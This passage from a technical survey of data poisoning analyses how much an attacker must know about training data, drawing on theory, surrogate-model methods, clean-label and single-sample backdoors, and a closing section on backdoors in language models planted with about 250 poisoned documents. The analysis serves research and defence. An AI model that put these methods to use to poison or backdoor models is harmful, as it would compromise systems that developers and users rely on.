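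This result is less relevant to data secrecy than it looks, because an attacker who hasn't seen D doesn't know the direction of the true line either. Knowing the line would be almost as useful as having D. The attacker could place all the poison slightly to one side of the true line, with the wrong label, and the victim's learned line would turn to fit the poison. In the paper's experiment, which used 1,000 training points, the researchers calculated the "data-aware" poison from the true line, not from the sample. This attack raised the error rate steadily as the poisoning budget grew from 0% to 20%, while three kinds of random poison had no consistent effect. Both the theorem and the experiment mostly show the value of knowing the distribution.

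The advantage of seeing the training set D is clearer when the attacker can only delete examples. An attacker who sees D can delete the examples closest to the true line, so that the victim can't tell exactly where it runs. An attacker who deletes examples without seeing them only leaves the victim with a slightly smaller ordinary sample, even if the attacker knows the true line.

### Attackers who don't know the distribution

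Beatson and colleagues showed that even a blind attacker, who knows only the general family the data distribution belongs to and doesn't know the victim's algorithm, can do provable harm. One of their examples is a person who submits false data along with the real data to hide their income from an online service.

Suppose a victim wants to know whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, and the attacker adds fake flips that follow the other rate. If half the flips are fake, the combined data show 50% heads in both cases, so the victim can't identify the true rate however many flips they collect. If 40% are fake, the data show 52% heads when the true rate is 60%, and 48% when it is 40%. The difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 4, so the victim needs about 25 times as many flips to detect it.

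Beatson and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of genuine examples. If α is between one half and three quarters and the victim doesn't know how the attacker generates the false data, then n examples are worth no more than about

n × (2α − 1)² / (1 − α)

clean ones. At 40% poison this is a tenth of n, and at 25% it is n itself, so the bound no longer shows any harm. They also analyse an attacker who spreads false data evenly over all possible inputs, against a victim who knows about it. By their formula, for inputs scaled to a space of volume 1, this does more harm than throwing away the same number of examples only if more than half the data are poison.

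These budgets are far larger than the 0.5% of the training set that StingRay could use against Drebin. The bounds also concern the worst case for the victim. A blind attacker doesn't know which coin is real, so it may imitate the real one by mistake and help the victim. But the bounds apply to every learning algorithm, whereas Deng and colleagues proved their main theorem only for LASSO.

### A theorem in the opposite direction

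Two later papers examine whether a victim can change its algorithm so that seeing the data no longer helps the attacker. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, proved that this is possible when the attacker adds examples. To illustrate how seeing the data can help, they describe an algorithm that answers "yes" if the number of heads in a long series of fair coin flips is divisible by 100. An attacker who must choose the false flips in advance can hardly affect the answer, but one who sees 5,037 heads can add 63 more to get a "yes".

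Their solution is subsampling. The victim collects m examples, many more than the n it needs, and trains on n of them chosen at random. The attacker may see all m examples but doesn't know which ones the victim will use. In the coin example, the attacker can count the heads in the full set but again can't predict the exact number in the random subset.

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended this to attackers who delete examples, change labels or replace examples altogether. They define equivalence as follows. Let A be a learning algorithm that uses n examples, and let A′ be the same algorithm with subsampling from m. Let T be any yes-or-no test of the trained model, such as whether it classifies one particular photograph as a dog. Then A and A′ are ε-equivalent if, for every test T and every distribution Q,

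|O(T) − W(T)| ≤ ε

where O(T) is the highest probability of a "yes" that any data-oblivious attacker can achieve against A, and W(T) is the highest that any data-aware attacker can achieve against A′. Both attackers have the same budget, as a share of the data. The test can describe an attacker's goal, so the definition covers targeted poisoning as well as general damage.

Blanc and Valiant prove that A and A′ are ε-equivalent if m is at least a constant times

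n⁴ × (ln c)² / ε⁴

where c is the largest number of options the attacker has for any one example. It is 2 for an attacker who can only keep or delete each example. If the attacker can replace an example with anything, c is the number of possible examples. For added poison, Blanc and colleagues had already found a bound with n⁴ × log c / ε², where c is again the number of possible examples.

The proof must account for data-aware attacks that no data-oblivious attacker can carry out. Suppose the attacker may change half the examples in a series of fair coin flips. A data-aware attacker can change whichever side came up less often, so the victim gets all heads or all tails, each half the time. No attacker who commits to one distribution in advance can produce this. But an attacker could get the same result by tossing a coin beforehand to decide whether to commit to all heads or all tails. Blanc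 and Valiant show that after subsampling, a random choice among data-oblivious attacks can always imitate a data-aware attack to within ε. At least one of those attacks must do as well as their average, so seeing the data gives the attacker at most ε more success.

The result also covers attackers whose knowledge falls between that of the two kinds of attacker. One sees each example as it arrives but not the later ones. Another commits to a fixed list of poisoned examples without seeing the data, like the data-oblivious attacker in Deng and colleagues' game.

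Blanc and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms don't need subsampling. These algorithms use the data only to estimate averages, and they work properly even if each estimate is slightly off. LASSO also depends on the data only through averages, but it normally uses their exact values. In the 400-row example, the attacker succeeds by exploiting chance differences between averages, which a statistical query algorithm would have to tolerate.

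### Whether the results conflict

Deng and colleagues show that seeing the data can make an enormous difference for LASSO on a training set of a particular size. This is compatible with the theorem of Blanc and colleagues that seeing the data makes almost no difference, because their theorem lets the victim collect more data and then choose a random part of it. They conclude from it that LASSO would have succeeded if it had subsampled first.

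Suppose the victim in the 400-row example instead collects 40,000 genuine rows and the attacker, whose budget grows in proportion, adds 4,000 poison rows. The victim then runs LASSO on 440 rows chosen at random, of which about 40 are poison. The attacker has seen all 40,000 genuine rows and attacks the feature with the most extreme score. That score is about 900 in the full set, but 400 genuine rows contribute only about 9 of it on average. The poison adds about 40, and the threshold is 120. The attacker's chance of winning drops from 99.8% to about 0.03%, despite having seen every genuine row. If the budget stayed at 40 rows, the random subset would usually contain no poison.

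Discarding 99% of the data is a large sacrifice, and the victim in this example can avoid it. If it trained on all the data and raised λ in proportion to the number of rows, to 12,000, the attacker's best feature would reach only about 4,900. Subsampling is useful to theorists because it works for every algorithm, but a particular algorithm may have a remedy that discards less data.

The equivalence also doesn't make the victim safe. If a data-oblivious attacker can defeat A, a data-aware attacker can defeat A′ about as often.

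However, a better algorithm sometimes needs more data too. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many different values a source produces, when it produces at most a million and all are equally likely. An attacker can delete a fixed share of the sample. If the attacker can't see the sample, about a thousand draws are enough for a rough estimate, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, but every algorithm needs about a million if the attacker can see it. In a small sample, the main clue to the number of values is how often a value appears twice, and an attacker who sees the repeats can delete them.

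When the attacker adds poisoned examples, Blanc and Valiant cite a result by Canonne and colleagues on testing whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero. With suitable settings, n examples are enough against a data-oblivious attacker, but a data-aware attacker raises the requirement to about n^(4/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000. Collecting more data doesn't always overcome the data-aware attacker's advantage. In one learning task with infinitely many possible examples, a victim can succeed against a data-oblivious attacker, but no finite amount of data is enough against a data-aware one. This doesn't contradict the equivalence, because the extra data it requires grows with the number of possible examples.

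### What this leaves open for neural networks

The theorem by Deng and colleagues doesn't apply to neural networks because it requires thousands of interchangeable features and an algorithm that either uses a feature or ignores it. The features a network learns from photographs aren't interchangeable, and an attacker with other photographs can find out a lot about which ones are easy to exploit. A network that fits details of its training examples might still have weaknesses specific to D, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did, but the theorem doesn't show that it has them or how much they would help an attacker.

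The equivalence formally covers neural networks, since A can be any learning algorithm, but the bound on the amount of data needed is impractically large. For a network trained on the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, the bound for added poison is about 10²⁵ images, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer might be enough in practice, though nobody has proved this for neural networks. Also, a developer with more images would normally train on all of them, and the theorem doesn't compare attackers against the resulting model.

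The equivalence also doesn't show that a real attacker with a guess D̂ would succeed. The data-oblivious attacker in the theorem knows Q exactly and always finds the best poison, however much computation that takes. An attacker who has scraped some similar photographs has only a rough idea of Q and relies on a surrogate model that may not identify the best poison.

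## Why several guesses can work better than one

An attacker with only a rough idea of the distribution can usually make several plausible guesses at the training data, for example by filling the gaps in a partial copy in different ways. The attacker can then design one set of poison to work on all the guesses, divide the poison budget among them, or try a different guess each time the victim retrains.

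No published study seems to have measured how an attack's success changes with the number of guessed training sets. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* listed attacks with limited information about the dataset as an open problem. The case for using several guesses therefore rests on arithmetic and on experiments that varied something similar, such as the number of surrogate models.

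### One set of poison for every guess

Suppose the attacker has m guesses, D̂₁, …, D̂ₘ, and trains a surrogate model on each of them together with the same poison P. As before, P has at most k examples, and A is a score for how well a model serves the attacker. The attacker can choose P to do well on average:

maximise [A(θ(D̂₁ ∪ P)) + … + A(θ(D̂ₘ ∪ P))] / m

or to do as well as possible on the guess where it does worst:

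maximise the smallest of A(θ(D̂₁ ∪ P)), …, A(θ(D̂ₘ ∪ P))

If A is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is the share of guesses on which the attack works. It estimates the attacker's real chance of success, provided the guesses are a fair sample of what D might be. The worst-case objective ignores how likely each guess is, so a single far-fetched guess can determine the choice of poison. It also needs a finer score than 1 or 0, because if no poison within the attacker's limits works on every guess, the smallest score is always 0.

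In the nearest-mean example, where the attack needs 23 poison points, suppose that five guesses call for 19, 20, 22, 23 and 25.

| Poison points | Guesses on which the attack works | Boundary on the true data (must be below 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 of 5 | 4.13 |
| 20 | 2 of 5 | 4.09 |
| 22 | 3 of 5 | 4.02 |
| 23 | 4 of 5 | 3.98 |
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 3.91 |

The average of the five answers is 21.8, so an attacker who relies on it plants 22 points and fails. An attacker who covers the worst guess plants 25 and succeeds, though 23 would have been enough. Averaging the answers differs from using the average objective, which would also lead the attacker to plant 25 points if the budget allowed, because 25 points work on all five guesses.

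Covering the highest guess works well if the attacker can draw guesses from the same distribution as D. D is then just one more draw, and each of the m + 1 datasets is equally likely to be the one that needs the most poison. The attack fails only if that one is D, so

chance of success = m / (m + 1)

or slightly more if there are ties. One guess gives 50%, five give 83% and 19 give 95%. The extra cost is modest in this example. If each class has 90 points with a standard deviation of 2, the amount of poison needed varies by about 4 points from sample to sample. Covering five guesses then takes about 4 more points on average than relying on one, and covering 19 takes about 7 more. An attacker with one guess could simply add a safety margin, but wouldn't know how large to make it.

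This calculation covers only how much poison to add. With images, the guesses may also call for different changes to each pixel, and there may be no poison that works for all of them.

### Many surrogate models, one dataset

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) provides the best experimental evidence that several surrogates can be better than one. One of its attacks slightly altered pictures of dogs so that a network trained on them would mistake a chosen bird for a dog. Because training starts from random parameters, even an attacker who has D can't know exactly which network the victim will end up with. Poison made on a single surrogate exploited that network's particular parameters and failed on a new one.

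They therefore optimized the poison's average effect across several networks instead of across guessed datasets. They kept 24 networks at different stages of training, repeatedly tested how the current poison would affect each one a few training steps later, and adjusted the poison to improve the average result. When a network finished training, they restarted it from new random parameters.

Huang and colleagues found that poison made with one network was ineffective. Success tended to rise as they added networks, and levelled off at around 24. Restarting the networks also seemed to help. The success rate was 60% with restarts and 51% when each network kept its original starting point. They call this improvement significant, but they report only 100 training runs, so a gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance.

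All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, the victim's own training set, so the experiment varied the starting parameters and the stage of training but not the guess at the data. Using several guessed datasets may well help in a similar way, since networks trained on different samples also end up with different parameters. But the 24 networks are a fair sample of what the victim might train, because an attacker can draw random starting parameters the same way the victim does, while guessed datasets are rarely such a fair sample of D.

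An extra surrogate takes computing time but uses none of the poison budget. It may still weaken the poison, because the same few examples have to work on more surrogates. Poison that Huang and colleagues designed to do general damage may have been limited in a similar way. It raised the error rate by only a few percentage points, and they suggest this was because it had to affect so many images at once.

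*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) handles the same uncertainty about training with a worst-case objective. The attacker starts from a trained surrogate, finds the nearby model on which the poison works worst, and improves the poison for that model. This method also leaves the guessed dataset unchanged.

More surrogates also helped in *Property Inference From Poisoning* (2021), where the attacker plants poison to learn general facts about the rest of the training data. The attack's accuracy rose with the number of surrogates and was close to its maximum at about 500. However, this attacker used the surrogates to choose which inputs to try on the victim's model, so the result is weak evidence of how many are useful for designing poison.

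### Making more guesses by resampling

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, varied the data itself. They attacked a system that combines numerical answers from many workers, rather than a trained classifier. The workers might, for example, rate the emotion in a text from −100 to 100. The system gives more weight to workers whose answers are usually close to the combined ones. The attacker adds fake workers to push the combined answers as far as possible from what they would be without the attack. To do this, the attacker has to estimate the original combined answers, but may know only some of the real workers' answers.

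The researchers made this estimate by bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. An attacker who has seen the answers of ten workers draws ten workers at random from those, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the combined answer. The attacker repeats this 500 times and averages the results. For comparison, the researchers ran the attack with a single estimate from all the observed answers.

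Fang and colleagues tested both versions on artificial data, on emotion ratings of 700 texts by 38 workers, and on weather forecasts. Fake workers made up 20% of the total. Bootstrapping worked better in most cases, though they describe the improvement as slight. They think it worked better because it gives a more accurate estimate.

It is hard to see why resampling would improve the attacker's estimate, since it adds no information about workers they haven't observed. Suppose the attacker has seen three answers, 10, 20 and 60, from workers with equal weight. The average is 30. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three answers with replacement, and the average over all of them is also 30. Unequal weights can make a small difference, but Fang and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge as the number of observed workers grows.

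The attack also averages the 500 estimates before it designs any poison, like the attacker who averaged 19, 20, 22, 23 and 25 and planted 22 points. The spread of the estimates would be more useful than their average, since it shows how uncertain the attacker should be.

Even the spread of the guesses would understate the uncertainty, because resampled guesses cluster around the attacker's own sample, wherever D is. In the nearest-mean example, an attacker with one sample of 90 points per class could resample it and find that the amount of poison needed varies by about 4 points. But D is also a random sample, and it differs from the true averages by about as much as the attacker's sample does, so the amounts the two samples require typically differ by more, about 5 points.

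### Guesses that share errors

Guesses from the same public source also share errors. Five downloads of a public dataset contain the same wrong labels, and they all lack the private records the victim added. If the victim filtered the data with a method the attacker doesn't know, all five still contain the records the victim removed.

Suppose the error in each guess has variance σ², and the errors of any two guesses have correlation ρ. The average of m guesses then has an error variance of

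σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and five guesses reduce the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, five guesses reduce it only to 60%, and no number of guesses can reduce it below half.

Covering the worst guess doesn't solve this either. In the large version of the nearest-mean example, a source with slightly wrong means left the attacker 362 poison points short. Five guesses from that source, each with 9,000 points per class, would typically differ by a few dozen poison points, and all of them would fall more than 200 short. An attacker might mistake their agreement for accuracy. One guess from a different source could be more useful than five more from the same one, even if it is less accurate by itself.

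An attacker can estimate how reliable each record is instead of making several complete guesses. *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach for systems that recommend products or films based on what users have clicked or bought. The attacker has a copy of these records from which the operator has removed some entries and altered others. If the copy shows no purchase, the user may not have bought the product, or the operator may have removed the record. With just 20 such doubtful records, there are about a million possible versions of the data.

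The researchers use a statistical model to estimate how often each user's and each product's records have survived unchanged, and from that, how likely each record is to be genuine. The surrogate recommender then learns about users and products mainly from the records that are probably genuine. This lets the attacker take many possible datasets into account without training a surrogate on each. In tests on two datasets and three types of recommender, this attack and a simpler one by the same researchers outperformed earlier attacks, especially when the data were incomplete or altered. The method probably wouldn't correct an error that affected all the records in the same way, because nothing in the copy would reveal it.

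### Dividing the budget

In the nearest-mean example, all the guesses require the same kind of poison, so poison planted for one guess also counts towards the others. Dividing the budget matters when the guesses require different kinds of poison, and poison made for a wrong guess does nothing.

Let s(b) be the chance of success with b poisoned examples when the guess is right. Suppose there are m equally likely guesses, exactly one of which is right. An attacker who spends the whole budget k on one guess succeeds with probability s(k) / m. An attacker who divides it equally succeeds with probability s(k / m). Dividing the budget is therefore better only if

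s(k / m) > s(k) / m

Splitting the poison between guesses fails when an attack needs a minimum amount. If an attack takes 23 points and the attacker has 40, two guesses get 20 each and neither can work. Using all 40 on one guess would succeed half the time. Similarly, an attacker looking for an unstable feature in LASSO can try j of d equally likely features and find it with probability j/d, but this takes j times as many poisoned rows as trying one.

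Dividing the poison among several guesses can work better if success falls off more gradually as the amount of poison decreases. The speech-recognition attack by Aghakhani and colleagues succeeded 87% of the time with 0.17% poison, 77% with about 0.10% and 23% with 0.04%. If an attacker had two equally likely guesses that called for different poison, using the full 0.17% on one would succeed about 43% of the time. Splitting it evenly would probably do better, since each guess would get 0.085%, only a little below the amount that succeeded 77% of the time. With four guesses, the two strategies would do about equally well, at 22% for one guess and 23% for a four-way split. These estimates assume that the different kinds of poison don't interfere with one another.

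Huang and colleagues tested whether poisoned images depend on being used together. They designed 5,000 poisoned pictures of dogs as one set, then planted only 500 of them. Those 500 worked better than 500 designed as a set of their own, possibly because a larger set is easier to optimise. An attack can still work after losing much of its poison, as long as enough remains. But all 5,000 pictures had the same purpose, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker mixed poison made for different guesses.

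### Repeated attempts

If the victim retrains regularly, the attacker can try one guess after another. With a chance of success p each time, r independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^r

If p is 0.2, five attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

Now suppose that half the time all the guesses share an error that makes every attempt fail, and that the rest of the time each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.4. A single attempt still has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%.

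| Attempts | At least one success, independent errors | At least one success, shared error half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

If errors are independent, an attacker who has failed five times still has a 20% chance of success on the sixth attempt. If the attempts may share an error, five failures make it 93% likely that they do, and the sixth attempt has only about a 3% chance of success. An attacker who can see that the attempts have failed should look for a different source of data.

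Chance also affects whether an attack succeeds, even when the poison and the data stay the same. Huang and colleagues made six sets of poison for the same bird and trained 300 networks on each. About half of the networks classified the bird as a dog. At that rate, if the poison stayed in place while the victim retrained five times, the attacker would have a 97% chance of fooling at least one version of the model. But success varied greatly between target images, and a target that is hard to poison remains hard in every run. The victim's next retraining may also undo a success.

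A failed attempt can make the next one easier. In the nearest-mean example, an attacker who has planted 19 points needs only four more if the victim keeps the old ones in the training set. But each attempt also gives the victim a chance to notice. If each attempt carries an independent 5% risk of discovery, the risk over five attempts is about 23%.

An attacker who can watch the victim learn doesn't have to prepare all the guesses in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a victim who updates the model after every example, and an attacker who can alter each example before the victim receives it. This attacker knows the learning method and can see the current model, but doesn't know the distribution the examples come from or which ones will come next. In one version of the attack, the attacker uses the examples seen so far to simulate a possible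 series of future ones and plans a change to each. The attacker carries out only the first change, then makes a new guess and plan when the next example arrives.

The attacker could average over several simulated futures at each step, but Zhang, Zhu and Lessard found that one was enough. This may be because the attacker makes a new guess at every step, so one bad guess does little harm to the attack. They also prove a limit on how much worse this attacker can do than one who knows the distribution, assuming that both find the best plan for what they know. If there are finitely many possible examples, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples the attacker has seen, so seeing four times as many halves the limit.

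## Attacks designed to need little knowledge of the data

An attacker who can't make a better guess about the rest of the training data can choose a goal that hardly depends on it. Backdoors are the main example, because the attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary data. The victim's clean examples then contain very little that contradicts the poison.

A simplified spam filter shows the difference. It scores each word by the percentage of messages containing that word that are spam. If "invoice" appears in 900 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, its score is 90%. An attacker who adds five messages that contain "invoice" and are labelled legitimate lowers the score only to 89.6%. Reaching 50% would take 800 such messages, and the attacker would need the counts in D to work that out. But a made-up word that appears only in five messages labelled legitimate scores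 0%, however many other messages the filter trains on.

### Why correct labels make it harder

An attacker who controls the labels can plant a backdoor with almost no knowledge of the training data. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put a simple trigger on 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, none of which showed birds, and labelled them as birds. When the trigger was added to test images, the trained network classified 88% of them as birds.

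The same trigger on 25 pictures of actual birds succeeded only 3% of the time. A network can learn to recognise those pictures from the birds in them, so training gives the trigger little weight. Simple triggers like this one had to be on 70% of the bird pictures to succeed more than 90% of the time. Earlier clean-label backdoors avoided this problem by using images from the victim's other classes, which an outsider may not have.

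The next four attacks use poison that looks correctly labelled, and they differ in what else the attacker must know.

### A known network and unknown training data

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker knows the victim's network and its parameters but none of its training data. This is realistic if the victim downloads a well-known public network, uses it to convert images into features and trains only the last layer. The attack has no trigger. It targets one unaltered image t, and the attacker makes the poison from an ordinary picture b of another class:

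poison = the x that minimises |f(x) − f(t)|² + β|x − b|²

The formula doesn't include D. It uses f(x), the list of features the network computes for x, and β, a number that sets the balance between the two terms. The first term gives the poison nearly the same features as the target, and the second keeps it looking like b, so that a human checker gives it b's label. If the last layer learns to give the poison that label, it will probably give the target the same one.

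The researchers tested the attack on a network trained to tell dogs from fish with 900 images of each. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, using one poisoned image for each, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

They caution that 100% success isn't generally possible. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, including the poison, so it could fit every example exactly. With many more examples than weights, it might have to misclassify some of them, and whether the poison was among them would depend on D.

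The attack was much harder when the victim retrained the whole network. In a test on CIFAR-10, retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again and no longer shared features with the target, an airplane. With 50 poisoned images per target and a modified method, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. This attacker knows the victim's exact network. Zhu and colleagues later designed their surrounding method for attackers who don't.

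### Examples of one class

In Zeng and colleagues' method, the attacker doesn't know the victim's network but has some training images from the target class. For example, a person might submit photographs of their own face to a company building a face-recognition system. They don't know who else will be in the system, but can collect other faces from the internet.

The attacker trains a surrogate on the public images, then briefly on those of the target class. Next, the attacker looks for a single pattern δ that makes the surrogate more confident about images it should already recognise:

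δ = the allowed pattern that minimises the total of ℓ(x + δ, t) over the attacker's images x of the target class t

If t is "bird", δ exaggerates the features the surrogate uses to recognise birds. The attacker adds δ faintly to a few bird pictures, and later adds a stronger version to any image they want the victim's network to mistake for a bird. Because δ resembles features the network learns anyway, correctly labelling the poisoned pictures no longer weakens the attack.

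Public images can replace the victim's other classes because many photographs share basic features, such as edges and textures. A surrogate learns what distinguishes birds by comparing them with other images, but those images don't have to be the victim's own. Zeng and colleagues argue that δ depends mainly on where the examples of the target class lie and much less on the boundaries with other classes. In support of this, a surrogate trained only on public images gave a success rate of 86% on CIFAR-10. Brief training on the target class raised the rate to 97%, but longer training lowered it again, perhaps because the surrogate overfitted.

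| Victim's training set | Attacker's public images | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of animal and vehicle) | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 97% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 public figures) | CelebA | 3 of 12,454 (0.024%) | 99.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | Caltech-256 | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 86% |

Three older clean-label attacks that used data from all classes never exceeded 6% success with the same amounts of poison, though most earlier work had used far more. The tests covered only one target class per dataset, so they give little evidence of how much success varies between classes.

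The surrogate's design made little difference. Success stayed between 82% and 100% for all nine combinations of three surrogate and three victim networks. The surrogate that classified images most accurately worked best, even when the victim used a different design. Demontis and colleagues, whose attacks aimed at general damage, had instead found that surrogates usually worked best when their complexity matched the victim's.

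### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker with the same knowledge can keep a simple trigger and choose more carefully which images to add it to. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) considers a supplier who provides all the images of one class, such as a plant species that grows only in their region. The supplier knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's network.

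One method puts the trigger on the least typical images in a class. If an image barely resembles others in its class, the victim's network can't easily learn the label from the image's own features, so training gives the trigger more weight. To find such images, the attacker runs the whole class through a public pretrained network and picks the images whose features are farthest from those of their nearest neighbours. In another version, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the class together with unrelated public images, then picks the images in the class with the highest loss.

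The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, when the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class. The unusual images are those with the most distant neighbours, as measured with a network pretrained without labels.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, unusual images | Signs, random images | Signs, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 45% | 92% | 6% | 11% |
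| Faint overlaid image | 38% | 53% | 42% | 48% |
| Wave pattern | 61% | 81% | 48% | 57% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing the images doubled the success of the patch. It helped much less on traffic signs, which look quite different from the pictures the network was pretrained on. In some of the sign tests, the version with unrelated public images did worse than random choice (20% against 26% in one case), although Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent. The datasets also differ in other ways. For example, ten per cent of the target class was 1% of all the training images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.38% on the signs.

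### Only the name of a class

In *DFB*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) go further and assume the attacker knows only that the victim's system has a certain class, such as "frog". The attacker collects pictures of frogs and other things from public sources and trains a network to tell them apart. The attacker then trains a second network to produce faint patterns that make frogs unrecognisable to the first.

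The previous trigger exaggerated the features of the target class, whereas this one hides them. The attacker adds the trigger to frog pictures that the victim will train on. Because it hides the features that would normally identify a frog, the victim's network learns to rely on the trigger.

With a fixed trigger, the attack worked on 99% of test images on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images (0.1% of the training set), 78% on Tiny-ImageNet with 25 (0.025%), and 73% on a set of about 4,000 traffic signs with 20 (about 0.5%). A second version uses a separate pattern for each training image, so the attacker must have those images.

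The paper is unclear about how much the public images differed from the training images. Ma and colleagues report that the two sets shared no classes. But their method requires public pictures of the target class, and they list frogs as the targets for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which they used as public data for each other.

A more recent attack uses even less poison, which may be mislabelled. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, report success rates of at least 90% with no more than 0.01% poison, which would be five images in a set the size of CIFAR-10. They consider attackers with various amounts of knowledge, including one with only public or synthetic data. They attribute the attack's success to the small number of training examples between two classes, which allows a handful of relabelled examples there to move the boundary a long way. The attack again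 relies on a lack of clean data to contradict the poison.

The minimum amount of poison an attack needs depends heavily on how researchers test it. Feng and colleagues list 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which a simple patch on mislabelled images exceeds 90% success. Ma and colleagues measured 94% success for such a patch on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1%.

### One poisoned example

A linear model can learn a backdoor from a single example if the attacker uses a direction in which the clean data don't vary. Suppose one pixel is blank in every clean image, and the attacker adds an image with a value of 3 in that pixel, zeros elsewhere and the label 1. A ridge regression chooses the pixel's weight w by minimising

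w² + (1 − 3w)²

The other data don't affect the solution, w = 0.3, because the pixel is zero in all of them. The model therefore predicts 0.9 for the poison whatever else is in the training set. If the model later gives some image a value of −1, the attacker can raise this to 1 by setting the pixel to about 6.7. The poison doesn't change the model's predictions on clean images.

*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) extends this to data with no unused direction. Earlier theorems about a single poisoned example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. In the paper's original version, the attacker needed to know the average and variance of the clean data's total extent in one direction. A later revision replaces these statistics with looser bounds, and the attacker chooses a direction at random.

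In the revised theorem for linear classifiers, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and four numbers:

- n, the number of clean training examples.
- R, a limit on the length of any clean input. The length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries.
- C, how strongly training favours fitting the examples over keeping the parameters small.
- B, a limit on the size of the model's outputs.

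With high probability, a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to every clean input. Let τ be a limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any clean input. If the poison has length r, the condition in the theorem amounts to

C × r² > C × n × τ × R × r + 1

The left side is the poison's pull on the model. The first term on the right is the most that n clean examples could pull the other way, and the 1 comes from the penalty on large parameters. The left side grows with the square of r, so it exceeds the right side if the poisoned example is long enough. The trained model then gives the attacker's label to every clean input to which the attacker adds the poison scaled up by B.

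The attacker doesn't need exact values for n or R, because overestimating either only makes the poison longer than necessary. But a guarantee can require poison so long that anyone checking the data would notice it. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, the size of CIFAR-10, a guarantee that holds with 99% probability requires an example about 4,700 times as long as the longest clean image.

The calculation assumes the worst case, but real examples partly cancel each other out, and much shorter poison was enough in tests on seven datasets. On three of them, including CIFAR-10, the poison was no longer than the longest clean example. In the classification tasks, the model gave every test input with the trigger the attacker's label, and its accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. The trigger for CIFAR-10 was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so it would obscure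 the picture.

The revised paper also proves a version of the theorem for neural networks with very wide layers, whose parameters change only a little during training. These networks must have no bias terms, which are constants added at each layer. Without them, making an input ten times larger makes the output ten times larger, so a sufficiently large trigger outweighs everything else in the input. Most networks in use have bias terms, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Peinemann and colleagues also don't examine whether the poison could get past a defence that screens for unusual examples.

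Deng and colleagues proved that an attacker who hasn't seen the data can be almost powerless, but they strictly limited the size of each poisoned row, and their attacker had to find a specific weakness in D. The one-poison result seems to conflict with theirs because it drops both restrictions, so the attacker can use any random direction and make the example as long as necessary.

### A fixed number of documents

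An attacker who assumes that success requires poisoning a certain share of the training data needs to know the dataset's size. Suciu and colleagues' malware attacker, who saw only a small sample of the training data, stopped after planting far too little poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that some backdoors in language models need roughly the same number of poisoned samples even as the dataset grows.

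The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They trained 72 models in all, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

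| Model | Training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents for the same share as in the smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. An attacker who tested the poison on the smallest model and then increased the number of documents in proportion to model size would have planted more than 20 times as many as the largest model required. The two smaller models gave similar results with half or double the usual amount of training text, so the number doesn't stay constant only because larger models learn faster from each example.

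This may be because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, just as ordinary emails don't contain the made-up word in the spam filter example. Adding more ordinary documents therefore gives the model no evidence against what it learns from the poison. In the nearest-mean example, by contrast, the poison had to shift an average, and every extra clean point made that harder.

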